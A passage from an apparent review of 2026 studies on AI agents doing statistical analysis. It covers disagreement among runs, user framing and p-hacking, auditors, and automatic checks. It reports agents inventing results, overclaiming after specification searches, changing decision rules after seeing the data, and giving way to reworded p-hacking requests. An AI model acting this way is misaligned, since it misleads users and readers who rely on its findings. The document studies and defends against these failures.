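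The verdicts look almost identical, but two out of 20 runs is compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 32%. The prompt also told the agents that an earlier study had found no general effect and asked them to test whether that finding was robust. The human teams also knew of that finding, because they had first replicated the earlier study. Agents and people may therefore have agreed partly because they started from the same published result.

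The number of specifications also depends on the instructions. The agents had to cover six outcomes and report the effects of both the number of immigrants in a country and the number arriving. That alone suggests 12 specifications, before the sensitivity checks the prompt requested. Yet three of the Codex runs reported only two each, and one Claude Code run reported 107.

### Do agents explore a narrower range than people?

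Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that Codex's methods were as diverse as the human teams' and that Claude Code's were more diverse. Huang and colleagues, by contrast, found that GPT-5.2 used a narrow set of methods when they ran it 158 times on the original questions from the finance study.

The two studies conflict mostly because they counted different things. For each question, Huang and colleagues, who used finance data, recorded only the method behind the one estimate that a run reported. Alizadeh and colleagues, who used immigration data, counted every specification that a run fitted, including robustness checks. An agent that tries 50 versions of a regression and reports one would therefore appear to use a narrow range of analyses in the first study and a wide range in the second.

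A large set of specifications can also include many duplicates. Of Claude Code's specifications, 35% were identical to at least one other on all 174 decisions that Alizadeh and colleagues coded. The largest identical group had 18 members, compared with three among the human teams. They also measured the similarity between pairs of specifications with the Jaccard index. The median was 0.70 for Codex pairs and about 0.45 for both human and Claude Code pairs. By this measure, Codex was clearly less diverse than people, although it fitted about as many specifications. Claude Code was about as diverse as people.

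In both studies, agents left out some approaches that experts used. In slides on the same experiment, Huang and colleagues (2026) list the choices behind the estimates of market efficiency. Among the human teams, 58% averaged the relative changes from one period to the next and 36% fitted a trend line, but every GPT-5.2 run fitted a trend line. About a third of the human teams removed or limited outliers, but none of the GPT-5.2 runs did.

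GPT-5.2 wrote its code from a description of the data without seeing them, so it had little reason to look for outliers. But the Claude agents in the SPY study could inspect their data, and 85% of them did not treat outliers either. None of the Claude agents used relative changes, and they may have favoured a trend line because they were told to find an average change per year.

In the immigration study, 32 of the coded decisions appeared in human specifications but in neither agent's. They included adding Hungary, Poland and four other Eastern European countries, and using factor analysis to combine the survey questions. The agents were prompted to focus on advanced welfare-state democracies, which probably discouraged some of the wider samples.

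Agents also made choices that people didn't. In 90% of its plans, Claude Code proposed repeating the analysis with one country left out at a time, which none of the human plans mentioned. Its main specification usually included both the number of immigrants and the number arriving as predictors of interest, which none of the 342 human specifications did. Huang and colleagues would have missed these choices because they sorted the agents' code into a list of options drawn from the human study. Alizadeh and colleagues used a program that searched the agents' code for patterns and may have misclassified some decisions.

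Using fewer methods did not always bring estimates closer together. The IQR of GPT-5.2's estimates was smaller than that of the human teams on three of the six finance questions, equal on one and larger on two. For the share of client trades made with market orders, the IQR was 4.1 points across GPT-5.2's runs and 0.8 across the human teams. This is evidence against Gao and Xiao's suggestion that the spread among agents sets a minimum for the spread among people. A user who gets varied answers from an agent can't conclude that experts would disagree at least as much.

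Miao and colleagues provide some evidence in the other direction. They used agents to sample plausible analyses of the immigration data, then checked where the results from 42 human teams fell among the agents' results. If both had the same spread, about 5% of the human results would fall in the most extreme 5% of the agents' distribution. Instead, 13.5% did, which suggests that the human results were more spread out.

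A narrower range of estimates can be an improvement. The relative-change method produced many of the most extreme human estimates, especially with daily data. When a measure is close to zero, a small movement can be an enormous percentage change, which the method then converts to an annual rate. After Huang and colleagues matched each team to the nearest method on their list, some human estimates were below −100,000% a year. Menkveld (2026), in a short post also called *AI "Errors"*, calls the absence of such estimates from the AI runs a "benevolent" error because it removes a bias.

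A clear statistical difference between agents and experts may not matter in practice. The difference was clearest on the share of trading done by clients, where the median estimate was −3.7% a year for the agents and −3.3% for the human teams. Nearly all the agent runs gave −3.7%, so even a small gap was easy to detect, but few readers would draw different conclusions from the two estimates.

### Shared habits within a model family

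People worry that if researchers all rely on a few AI models, they will use more similar methods and make the same mistakes, which is often called homogenisation. The SPY study shows how this could happen even when agents as a group disagree. For market efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet agents used autocorrelation, while all 50 Opus agents used variance ratios. Across both models, 58% of agents used autocorrelation and 42% used variance ratios. The human teams in the finance study were also divided, at 37% and 63% respectively. A researcher who ran only Opus would have seen no disagreement about a choice on which experts differ.

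The Opus and Sonnet agents also differed on technical details. To estimate the change in quoted spreads, 86% of the Opus agents and 10% of the Sonnet agents used logarithms. To measure trading volume, 80% of the Opus agents and half of the Sonnet agents used dollars. Almost all the Codex agents that *When AI Analysts Disagree* added as a check counted shares. The choice of AI company made little difference when the question was precise. The median change in quoted spreads was −6.2% a year for both Claude and Codex.

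These habits seem to persist across some versions of a model. When Huang and colleagues repeated their experiment with o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, those models used methods similar to GPT-5.2's. All four are OpenAI models from 2025, so newer models may behave differently.

Gao and Xiao argue that developers should not train agents to eliminate this variation. They say agents choose different measures because the research literature contains several, and that a model that always picked the same one would hide real uncertainty. This argument is reasonable for the choice between dollars and shares, where both answers are useful, but weaker for differences caused by coding mistakes or unsuitable methods, which also add to the spread.

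Running agents from two or three companies is probably a better way to learn how much a result depends on the analyst than running one agent many times. It would have revealed the disagreement about market efficiency. It may not reveal approaches that all the models leave out, such as the wider samples of countries in the immigration study, so an expert still has to consider which reasonable analyses are missing.

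## How a user's expectations change the result

People usually have some idea of the answer when they give an agent a question. Suppose the clinic's manager is sure that reminders work. She might state this belief when she uploads the files, ask the agent for evidence that supports it, or tell the agent to keep trying analyses until one is significant, which researchers call p-hacking.

In the clinic's data, the fall in missed appointments is significant if the agent counts only no-shows, but not if it also counts late cancellations. If the manager states a belief, the first definition might seem more sensible to the agent. If the manager asks for support, the agent has a reason to report only that definition. If the manager tells it to search, the agent would try both definitions, then perhaps different age groups and days of the week. In all three cases the manager could receive the same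 report, with correct code and a significant result, and a reader could not tell how the agent reached that result.

### Five framings of the same question

Bertran and colleagues compared these kinds of influence in nearly 5,000 runs. They used the data on football referees, a randomised trial of whether AI assistance makes programmers slower, and an American election survey on television news and political views. Each of their four models, from 2025, worked under five framings:

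- neutral
- sceptical, with the hypothesis described as implausible
- favourable, with the hypothesis described as plausible
- supportive, with a request to find supporting specifications within accepted practice
- p-hacking, with open encouragement to search for a supportive result

The share of runs in which the AI called the hypothesis "supported" was lowest with the sceptical framing and highest with the p-hacking one. The gap was 34 percentage points for television news and 66 for the programming trial.

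Most of that gap came from the requests to search. The sceptical and favourable framings, which only express an opinion, gave fairly similar results, and on the football and programming data their p-values were almost indistinguishable from those of the neutral framing. The 66-point gap therefore shows how much a determined user can change these models' results, but it overstates the effect of mentioning a hunch.

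### What the AI auditor removed

Bertran and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit every run. The auditor read the full transcript, including the code and its output, so it could check whether the reported numbers came from the analysis. This check mattered because some agents in pilot runs had written confident reports with entirely invented results. The auditor scored each run from 0 to 10 on 13 points, such as whether it estimated the right quantity and whether the conclusion went beyond the evidence, and gave an overall verdict. The table shows the percentage of runs that failed the audit.

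| Model | Sceptical | Neutral | Favourable | Supportive | P-hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 41 | 48 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21 | 29 | 21 | 39 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 13 | 19 | 17 | 33 | 57 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 31 | 29 | 31 | 82 | 84 |
| All four | 21 | 23 | 22 | 53 | 57 |

The auditor rejected more than half of the runs in which the user had asked for support or p-hacking, mostly because the agents had searched through specifications and overclaimed. Removing these runs narrowed the gap between the framings but did not close it. Many of the remaining analyses were presumably sound on their own, and an auditor that judges one run at a time has no reason to reject a sound analysis, even if the agent chose it for its result.

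The failure rates also depend on the judge. In the first row, Sonnet 4.5 assessed its own model's work and marked very few of the runs with milder framings as failures. Sonnet may have done better work than the other models, or it may have been lenient towards analyses like its own. If the transcripts included the user's instructions, the auditor could also have marked a run down for the request as well as for the analysis.

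In just under 1% of runs, the agent got the direction of its own result wrong, for example by reporting "supported" when the estimate pointed the other way, and the auditor did not reliably catch this mistake. Bertran and colleagues corrected these verdicts with a fixed rule that compared the sign of the estimate with the direction the hypothesis predicted. A user can add such a check in one line of code.

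### Direct requests for a significant result

Newer models sometimes refuse to p-hack. Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026), in *Do Claude Code and Codex p-Hack?*, ran 640 sessions with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 Codex on data from four published papers that had found no effect. Both agents refused an explicit request to produce significant results and described it as misconduct.

But some other framings overcame this reluctance, and the agents then produced inflated estimates. According to Miao and colleagues' summary of the study, ordinary prompts and prompts that merely favoured one direction produced only modest shifts. This agrees with what Bertran and colleagues found in older models.

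A refusal is useful because it shows the user that something is wrong with the request. But it doesn't protect readers of the finished report, because the user can reword the request and doesn't have to mention the first attempt.

### A belief with no instruction to act on it

In July 2026, Miao and colleagues found that beliefs had a much larger effect than in the studies described so far, where they looked fairly harmless. They gave agents in Claude Code, using Sonnet 4.6, a persona, which was a paragraph describing a scientist with a strong view. One scientist thought immigration undermines support for the welfare state, and the other thought it does not and may even strengthen it. Agents with either persona were told to analyse the data rigorously, and none were asked for a particular result. The study used similar pairs for three other questions, about coffee and health, social media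 and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight.

Each agent worked in ten rounds. In each round, it fitted ten specifications, looked at the results and explained what it would change. After 100 specifications, it picked one as its headline finding. Miao and colleagues ran 20 agents per persona on each question, 160 in all, and kept the 137 whose final analysis passed a review by another model.

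On immigration, the pro-immigration agents' headline estimates were on average 0.020 higher than the other group's. For each one-point rise in immigrants' share of the population, they reported a change in support for welfare that was 2 percentage points more positive. The agents' beliefs therefore made more difference than the full width of a single analysis's 95% confidence interval, which averaged about 1.4 points.

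Human analysts show a similar gap. In *Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) reanalysed the many-analyst study of immigration and found that teams' results tended to follow their views. Among the 42 teams that Miao and colleagues took from that study, the gap was 0.028, so the agents' gap was about 72% as large. That percentage depends on how strong the personas were, and milder ones might have produced a much smaller gap.

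The gap in z-scores, a measure of statistical significance, was 5.7 between the two groups of agents and 0.6 between the two groups of human teams. A reader who judged the reports by their p-values would have thought the agents' opposing findings were much better established than the human teams'.

The same pattern appeared for the other three questions, with GPT-5.4 in Codex, and when every agent had to estimate the same fixed quantity. Miao and colleagues also shuffled the immigration figures between countries and years, which removed any real connection with attitudes. The two groups still differed by 0.008, two-fifths of the original gap, and this difference must have come from the agents' choices.

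### Exploration and selection

Because the agents saved all 100 specifications, Miao and colleagues could see when the gap appeared. The two groups got nearly identical results in round 1. The gap grew over the following rounds as the agents tried different kinds of analysis, which the paper calls exploration, and grew again when each agent picked its headline finding, which it calls selection.

An invented example shows how they separate exploration from selection. Suppose that both groups' specifications average −0.2 in round 1. By round 10, the anti-immigration agents' specifications average −0.6 and the pro-immigration agents' average 0.2, so exploration has widened the gap from 0 to 0.8. If the headline findings then average −1.2 and 0.8, the final gap is 2.0, and selection has added the other 1.2. In the real data, exploration and selection both contributed substantially to the gap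 for all four questions.

Much of the exploration on immigration concerned whether to measure it by the number of immigrants living in a country (the stock) or the number arriving (the flow). After adjusting for the other choices, the odds of a positive estimate were about 5.3 times higher with flows and about 89% lower with stocks. The odds that an agent used flows were 2.2 times higher with the pro-immigration persona. Both measures are defensible, so a reviewer who sees only one has no reason to object to it.

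The agents' notes show how a belief can influence a technical decision. Two agents with opposing personas ran nearly the same simple regression, and both got a small negative effect. The anti-immigration agent accepted the result as consistent evidence. The pro-immigration agent suspected that the result reflected other differences between countries and decided to add country fixed effects, which remove any difference that stays the same over time.

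That decision was reasonable, and it did not obviously help the agent's side. Across all the specifications, country fixed effects made a positive estimate somewhat less likely. But the agent looked for a flaw only in the result that went against its side. If it keeps revising such results and stops when one supports its side, the search as a whole can be biased even if each revision is sensible.

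### A belief that changed little

Alizadeh and colleagues also tested whether stating a belief in the prompt changed the result on the immigration question, and found almost no effect. They began the prompt by telling the agent that it was a social scientist who believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies, and who therefore favoured tougher immigration laws. In a separate test, they instead told the agent to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. Claude Code (Opus 4.7) and Codex (GPT-5.5) completed 20 runs in each condition.

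| | Neutral | Stated belief | Told to select supportive results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: average estimate (standard deviations) | −0.008 | −0.007 | – |
| Claude Code: significant negative estimates | 19% | – | 26% |
| Claude Code: verdict of "supported" | 2 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Codex: average estimate (standard deviations) | −0.008 | −0.007 | – |
| Codex: significant negative estimates | 23% | – | 25% |
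| Codex: verdict of "supported" | 3 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

Among the human teams, the average was −0.013 for those most opposed to immigration and −0.001 for those with moderate views. The agents' averages changed little, and the small changes went against the stated belief.

The evidence on verdicts is weaker. Claude Code's rise from 2 to 5 is well within what chance could produce, but with so few runs, a real increase from 10% to 25% could easily go undetected. Such an increase would matter to anyone who relied on the verdict, so this result is better described as "no detectable effect" than as "no effect".

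The user's belief may have changed how the agents worked. Claude Code included more countries, while Codex more often used fixed effects and added the 1990 survey. None of these shifts was statistically detectable on its own, and the two agents' shifts were uncorrelated across 193 coded decisions. The shifts also did not match the choices that separate anti-immigration researchers from others.

### An instruction that changed the verdicts

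Instructing Claude Code to select supportive results raised the share of runs with a verdict of "supported" from 10% to 90%, although the estimates behind those verdicts changed much less. Someone who read only the conclusions would have thought the evidence was overwhelming, and a plot of every coefficient would have shown little sign of a problem.

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute this mainly to missing decision rules. A decision rule defines in advance what would count as support, for example at least four of six coefficients being negative and significant. Eleven of Claude Code's 20 neutral plans contained one, compared with eight of the 20 plans written under the instruction. Of the 12 runs under the instruction that had no rule, at least 10 concluded "supported".

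The paper's counts suggest that this is only a small part of the explanation. In the neutral condition, two of the nine runs without a rule reached "supported", and none of the 11 runs with a rule did. Under the instruction, 18 runs reached "supported". At most 12 of those could have been runs without a rule, so at least six of the eight runs with a rule must also have reached "supported".

Writing a rule into the plan did not keep the user's expectations from influencing the verdict. Some of the rules were probably easier to satisfy. The agents seem to have ignored others, since only two of the 20 conclusions quoted a rule from the plan, down from 10 in the neutral condition. In one run, the agent introduced a new rule after seeing the results and declared support because 16 of its 18 main estimates were in the expected direction. Those estimates came from overlapping survey data, so they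 are not 18 separate pieces of evidence.

Codex's verdicts hardly changed, but its estimates may have. The share of significant positive effects, which count against the hypothesis, fell from 15.8% to 5.0%. This looks like weak evidence that the instruction steered Codex's choices, because an agent looking for negative effects would be expected to report fewer positive ones. Alizadeh and colleagues instead take the fall as a sign that the instruction did not steer those choices. With 20 runs, the fall could also be chance.

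Claude Code and Codex were both leading products in the first half of 2026, yet they differed by 13 verdicts out of 20 on the same request. This makes it hard to generalize about how AI responds to such an instruction.

### Why the two immigration experiments disagree

In both experiments, agents received an anti-immigration belief and the same survey data, but the results differed. Several differences in the experiments' designs may explain this.

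| | Miao and colleagues | Alizadeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Sonnet 4.6, with a check on GPT-5.4 | Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 |
| How the belief was given | A paragraph, with a reminder in every round | One sentence at the start |
| Comparison | Anti-immigration with pro-immigration | Anti-immigration with neutral |
| How the agent worked | Ten rounds, each revised after seeing the last | A written plan, then the analysis |
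| Estimate compared | One headline finding per run | Average of every model in the run |

The last row explains part of the disagreement. An average over every model in a run cannot show selection, because it is the same whichever model the agent emphasises. But Miao and colleagues also saw the gap in the average of each round's ten specifications, before any agent had selected a preferred one. If the agents in the other experiment had explored in the same way, their averages should have moved at least a little.

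The size of the gap also depends on the comparison group, since two opposing beliefs will usually produce a larger gap than one belief and a neutral prompt. On this question, an anti-immigration belief may also have had less room to change the result than a pro-immigration one. Of the specifications that Miao and colleagues collected, 71% gave a negative estimate, so an agent would often have found a negative effect without being told to expect one.

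Resisting a user's belief does not seem to require a recent model, since beliefs had only modest effects on the 2025 models that Bertran and colleagues tested. Improvement in newer models is therefore a possible but less convincing explanation.

The rounds of revision are probably the most important difference. In the first round, before the agents had any results to react to, the opposing personas made almost no difference. The gap appeared as the agents revised their analyses, with a reminder of their perspective each time. An agent that writes a plan before it sees any estimates has fewer chances to treat welcome and unwelcome results differently. Claude Code did fit far more models than it had planned, but the task did not require it to reconsider its approach ten times.

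One experiment could test most of this. It would use a single model and the immigration data, and give each agent an anti-immigration, pro-immigration or neutral prompt. Half the agents would get one sentence and half would get repeated reminders. Half would plan once and half would revise over ten rounds. Every run would record both its headline estimate and the average of all its models. With 20 runs in each combination, that makes

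3 × 2 × 2 × 20 = 240 runs,

or about $400 at the $1.68 per run that Miao and colleagues paid for Sonnet 4.6. If the rounds are responsible, the gap should appear with ten rounds even when the belief is a single sentence. If the reminders are responsible, it should follow them instead. A gap that appears only in the headline estimates would point to selection. Repeating the experiment with Opus 4.7 would show whether the model matters.

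An easier first step would be to compare the headline estimates from each of the existing Claude Code and Codex runs, although this would still leave out the pro-immigration side.

### Tests where the right answer is known

None of these experiments can show which agents were right, because nobody knows the true effect of immigration on support for welfare. Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, avoided this problem by simulating the prices of medical procedures at 50 hospitals and building in the effect of a merger on 18 of them. They then tested whether fourteen models reached the correct conclusion, both with a neutral prompt and with cues about which outcome the user wanted.

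The effect was delayed and differed between groups in the data, so analysts could in good faith measure it in different ways. For example, if a merger has no effect on prices in its first year and raises them by 10% in its second, an analyst who averages the two years reports 5%, one who looks only at the second year reports 10%, and one who stops after the first reports no effect. A cue about the desired answer can affect which of these analyses seems most natural.

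Allen and Peterson found that the models most likely to be right with a neutral prompt were often the ones whose results shifted most when the prompt indicated what the user wanted. They suggest that a more capable model can find more ways to analyse the data and is better at inferring what the user hopes for. Choosing an agent by its benchmark score could then mean choosing one that is easier to sway.

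Part of this pattern may be arithmetic. A model that is right 30% of the time with a neutral prompt can lose at most 30 percentage points, while one that is right 90% of the time can lose 90. A weak model that gives the wrong answer whatever the prompt would look stable but be unreliable. The study is from February 2026, so it does not show whether models released since then have the same weakness.

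### Limiting the influence

The simplest precaution is to leave the expected answer out of the prompt. Including it may do little harm, but the agent rarely needs it. It does need the estimand and any choices the user has already made. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented specification of one human team from the football study and let them depart from it where they saw good reason. Their estimates clustered around the team's original figure, so the choices left open made little difference in that analysis.

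Users should also decide before the analysis what counts as support, then apply that rule themselves or with a short program. The Claude Code runs show that a rule in the agent's own plan is not enough. In the clinic, the rule might be that the risk difference for no-shows must be negative with a 95% interval that excludes zero. Anyone can check the output against this rule without reading the agent's conclusion.

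When the answer matters, a user can run the agent again and state the opposite belief. If both runs give about the same estimate, the belief probably had little influence. If the estimates differ, the specifications will show which choices caused the difference. Miao and colleagues build on this idea with a measure called the m-value, which compares a reported result with the results of many other defensible analyses.

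These precautions help honest users, but readers also need protection from someone who tries many prompts and reports only the one that gave the result they wanted. Bertran and colleagues recommend publishing the exact prompts along with the code and data. Readers could then see whether a published prompt asked for a particular result, but not whether the user had tried other prompts first.

Thomas, Gligoric and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, address a similar problem in studies that use language models to generate or label data, where researchers can adjust the prompt and settings until they get the result they want. They propose preregistering the study for a model that has not been released yet. Researchers cannot tune the prompt on that model in advance, so its first run is a fairer test. The same approach could work for analysis agents,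 although a prompt tuned on one model may still favour the same result on its successor if the two tend to respond in similar ways.

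## Automatic checks on an analysis

Programs and other models can detect many of the errors described so far, including some that are not visible in the written report. A user would start with a fixed plan, add assertions while the agent prepares the data, and apply the other checks once there is a result. Each check catches different errors, so passing one is weak evidence that the analysis would pass the others.

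### A fixed analysis plan

A plan written in advance makes it harder for an agent to choose a specification because of its result, and the only extra work is writing it. The most useful plans also specify what to do when the data are inadequate. *ProCARE* (2026), a system for automating clinical studies, sets conditions of this kind. In one of its tasks, an agent has to analyse adverse events in a group of surgical patients, but the tables that should describe each event are empty. Under these conditions, the agent must use the screening pages to calculate how common events are, and then stop. In another task, the agent may draw a Kaplan-Meier curve only if the file has enough valid dates in the right order. Without a stopping rule, an agent might invent the missing figures, as MiniMax-M3 did in its meta-analysis.

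If the agent writes the plan, the user should approve one version and keep it, because the next version may differ. *Discovering Models for Experimental Quantum Systems with Agentic AI* (2026) had an agent write a research plan 30 times from the same document. The plans shared a core of models and analysis steps but varied beyond that, perhaps partly because the agent found different papers each time. The researchers then repeated only the analysis, using one fixed plan. The clinic could do the same. If runs that share a plan agree, but runs that each write their own plan don't, the disagreement comes from choices in the plan, which the clinic can make itself.

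A plan may contain errors, and an agent may not follow it. In the eye study, the agent kept including a variable that the plan had excluded. A short program can detect this mistake by comparing the variables in the fitted model with those listed in the plan.

### Assertions on the data

An assertion is a line of code that stops the program if a condition is false. The clinic might use these:

- The joined table has 200 rows and 200 different patient numbers.
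- Each group has 100 patients.
- The "missed" column contains only 0 and 1.
- Every reminder has an earlier date than its appointment.

The first check would have stopped the analysis at 217 rows. Zhou and colleagues recommend checking after each important step, because the cause of an error is often hard to identify when the error appears later. A strange risk difference could come from the join, the missing-value codes or the model, but a wrong row count immediately after the join points to the join.

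Assertions run almost instantly, but someone has to know the facts they test. An agent that writes its own assertions after looking at the joined table could easily require the 217 rows it sees there, even if the join produced the wrong number.

Assertions also miss whatever nobody thought to test, and errors that span several rows are easy to overlook. If a patient's age is 54 at one visit and 45 at the next, both values look normal and would pass a range check. Agents seem to overlook such errors too. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Bendinelli and colleagues in which cleaning agents found errors within single rows but missed those that spanned rows.

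### Repeated runs with different models

Cui and Alexander recommend running an analysis many times, with models from at least two providers, which shows how much the result varies from run to run. The studies of immigration and trading reported costs of $1.68 to $3.17 per run for Claude agents, so ten runs would cost about $17 to $32.

Repeating an analysis does little about mistakes that the agent makes every time. In *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted about 100 tasks three times each. It passed 65 every time and failed 28 every time, so picking the best of three runs could have helped with only the other seven. Comparing the answers might have flagged some of the 28, but only where the agent failed in different ways. DeepSeek-3.2 and GPT-4o had mixed outcomes on 21 or 22 tasks, so repetition would have helped them more.

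### Two tests with shuffled data

Runs can also agree because an agent tends to find an effect whether or not there is one. A user can test for this by giving the agent data that contain no effect. In April 2026, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, developed this idea into two tests for yes-or-no questions. The agent answers each question with a score from 0 (a strong "No") to 100 (a strong "Yes"). The procedure has five steps:

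1. Make five versions of the task that should all have the same answer. One adds irrelevant columns, one replaces the column names with labels such as "feature1", and one swaps the names around. The other two begin with a strong belief that the answer is "Yes" or "No".
2. Run the agent 20 times on each version, which gives 100 scores.
3. Shuffle every column separately, which breaks any link between them, and collect another 100 scores in the same way.
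4. Apply the Yes check, which asks whether the average score on the real data is reliably above 50. A program draws 100 scores at random from the real-data scores, allowing repeats, and takes their average. It does this 10,000 times. The agent passes if fewer than 5% of these averages are 50 or lower.
5. Apply the Overlap check, which asks whether the agent answers differently when the data are only noise.

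The Overlap check uses the overlap coefficient,

OVL = ∫ min(f_real(x), f_shuffled(x)) dx,

where each f is a smoothed curve showing how often the agent gave each score x. The coefficient is 0 if the two curves never overlap and 1 if they are identical. The agent passes if it is below 0.2.

With three possible answers instead of a scale, the integral becomes a sum. Suppose that an agent answers as follows:

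| Answer | Share on real data | Share on shuffled data | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Unsure | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Yes | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The overlap is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.4, so the agent fails. It would pass the Yes check, because its average on the real data is 80 with the three answers scored as 0, 50 and 100. The 0.2 threshold is strict, and a user can choose another. The agent is still seven times as likely to answer "Yes" on the real data as on noise, so its answer carries some information.

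### Results on 11 datasets

Rewolinski and colleagues applied both tests to GPT-5.2-Codex on 11 datasets from the BLADE benchmark.

| Question | Average score, real data | Average score, shuffled data | Overlap | Checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do better-looking instructors get higher ratings? | 69.9 | 7.2 | 0.00 | Both |
| Do humans lose more teeth than other primates? | 93.9 | 26.5 | 0.02 | Both |
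| Do dark-skinned footballers get more red cards? | 64.3 | 23.2 | 0.05 | Both |
| Do age, sex and help affect how well chimpanzees crack nuts? | 70.0 | 30.4 | 0.07 | Both |
| Does gender affect mortgage approval? | 53.5 | 29.8 | 0.10 | Both |
| Do schools with fewer students per teacher do better? | 55.8 | 17.3 | 0.28 | Yes check only |
| Do group size and location decide contests between monkeys? | 29.9 | 24.5 | 0.54 | Neither |
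| Do people prepare less for hurricanes with feminine names? | 27.6 | 21.1 | 0.55 | Neither |
| Does a simplified page layout help dyslexic readers? | 21.4 | 24.6 | 0.68 | Neither |
| Do people with children have fewer affairs? | 20.5 | 30.5 | 0.75 | Neither |
| Does children's tendency to follow the majority vary with culture and age? | 34.5 | 31.9 | 0.84 | Neither |

A single run could have answered "Yes" to any of the 11 questions, although six of them failed at least one check. Five failed both, but this does not mean that the agent made a mistake. The checks only show that a "Yes" would be unsupported, and the agent's average answer to those five questions was "No".

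Rewolinski and colleagues warn that the positive conclusion on the schools question may not come from the data. But the agent's average scores on real data and on noise were further apart for this question than for the mortgage question, which passed the check. Its scores on the real school data varied widely, with a standard deviation of 19.9, so some of them looked like scores on noise. The overlap is therefore probably due more to the agent's inconsistency on real data than to a tendency to find effects in noise.

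GPT-5.2-Codex sometimes answered "Yes" on shuffled data. For the question about affairs, it got p-values of 0.78 and 0.87, neither of them significant, but still gave a score of 80. For the chimpanzee data, it tried several models and based a weak "Yes" on the only significant result, for sex (p = 0.012). Most of the false positives came from misreading p-values or favoring the most significant test.

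Both tests miss errors that come from a real association in the data. For example, an agent might fail to adjust for age when young patients get more reminders and also miss more appointments. Shuffling removes this association, so the agent's answers will differ between real and shuffled data, and the agent will pass both tests with the wrong conclusion.

With a large dataset, an agent may also pass the checks with an effect too small to matter, so the researchers replaced the shuffled data with data in which the predictors explained 1% of the variation in the outcome. The football and mortgage questions then no longer passed both checks. This version would probably be more useful to a school deciding whether to hire more teachers, because the school needs to know whether the benefit is worth the cost.

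The full procedure of 200 runs would cost about $340, at $1.68 per run. For eight of the 11 questions, five to ten runs on each kind of data nearly always gave the same classification as 100. The football question needed about 15 runs, and the ones about schools and mortgages needed 50 or more. Two or three runs are too few. If they all score above 50, every average drawn from them will also be above 50, and the Yes check will look overwhelmingly significant.

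### Asking an agent how sure it is

Asking for a confidence rating would take much less computation, so Rewolinski and colleagues tested that too. They gave each finished analysis to a second agent, also using GPT-5.2-Codex, that could read the code but not run anything. It had to estimate how many of 100 repeated analyses, with slightly different reasonable choices, would give a more positive answer. If 80% of the other runs gave a more positive answer, a well-calibrated agent would estimate about 80.

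The agent's estimates were weakly related to the actual percentages. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if the two had the same order, was 0.34 on real data and 0.18 on shuffled data. Most estimates lay between 30 and 70, regardless of the actual percentage.

These results show that a confidence rating can't replace repeated runs as a measure of stability. The correlation was lowest on shuffled data, where a user would most need a warning. The results don't rule out every use of confidence ratings, since judging whether an analysis is correct may be easier than predicting how other runs will turn out.

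### Running many specifications

An agent that passes the shuffled-data tests may still have reported a result that another defensible specification would change. Multiverse analysis tests for this by running many such specifications and reporting all the results. It used to take more work than most research teams could afford. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao divide the work between several agents, using Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, and apply it to published papers:

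1. One agent reproduces the paper's main estimates. The analysis stops here if it can't.
2. Another lists the options for every choice, such as the sample, the outcome and the control variables. It includes options it suspects are wrong and does not judge them.
3. A third rates each option as valid, questionable or invalid. It asks whether the option measures the same quantity, suits the study's design and differs from the other options. It also decides how to calculate the p-values.
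4. A fourth writes a script that runs every combination of the valid options for the most important choices.
5. A fifth checks the script against the list and recomputes three random results. Nobody uses the results until the serious errors have been fixed or answered.

Each added choice multiplies the number of specifications, and five choices with three options each already give 3⁵ = 243. The procedure therefore varies only four to eight choices and fixes the rest.

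The agent screens the options before any alternative estimates are computed, so it can't reject an option because of its result. But the published estimate is already known, and a model with enough statistical knowledge could guess which options would cast doubt on it.

### Ten published papers

Gao and Xiao tested ten papers from a leading management journal, which they do not name to protect the authors. The table shows how many specifications agreed with the published direction, and how many were also significant at the 5% level. Papers D and F each had two outcomes or analyses.

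| Paper | Specifications | Same direction (%) | Also significant (%) | Most important choice or check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 216 | 100 | 30 | Control variables measured after the treatment |
| B | 243 | 72 | 9 | Level of clustering |
| C | 176 | 95 | 3 | Level of clustering |
| D | 96 and 96 | 99 and 40 | 78 and 7 | A subsample selected after the treatment |
| E | 108 | 22 | 0 | Already-treated units in the comparison group |
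| F | 96 and 74 | 100 and 68 | 67 and 20 | Form of the treatment variable |
| G | 110 | 95 | 17 | Data cleaning and a small number of clusters |
| H | 180 | 77 | 0 | A test based on the random assignment |
| I | 168 | 64 | 10 | Adjustment for different trends |
| J | 192 | 93 | 47 | A test for effects before the treatment |

The published result usually kept its direction but often lost its statistical significance. Paper C calculated standard errors as if smaller units were independent, although the treatment applied to whole areas. Clustering the standard errors by area raised the p-value of the paper's own specification from below 0.001 to 0.15 and left the estimated effect unchanged.

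The share of significant results can make a paper look better or worse than it is. Paper J had one of the highest shares, but 90 of its 91 significant specifications also found an "effect" before the treatment happened. On the other hand, a real effect with a published p-value of 0.04 will lose significance under almost any specification with a slightly larger standard error, so a low share may only mean that the study was small.

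Some papers had more robust results. All 216 specifications for Paper A found an effect in the published direction, although the typical effect was about half the published size. The published text was a less reliable guide to robustness. Five of the ten papers contained a specific statement that their own data contradicted, for example that clustering differently did not affect the results.

The ten papers were not a random sample, so the table does not show how common fragile results are. The procedure also takes the data as given, so it can't detect errors in collecting them. It took 2.0 to 4.9 hours of agent time per paper and cost $28 to $96.

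### When a second model screens the choices

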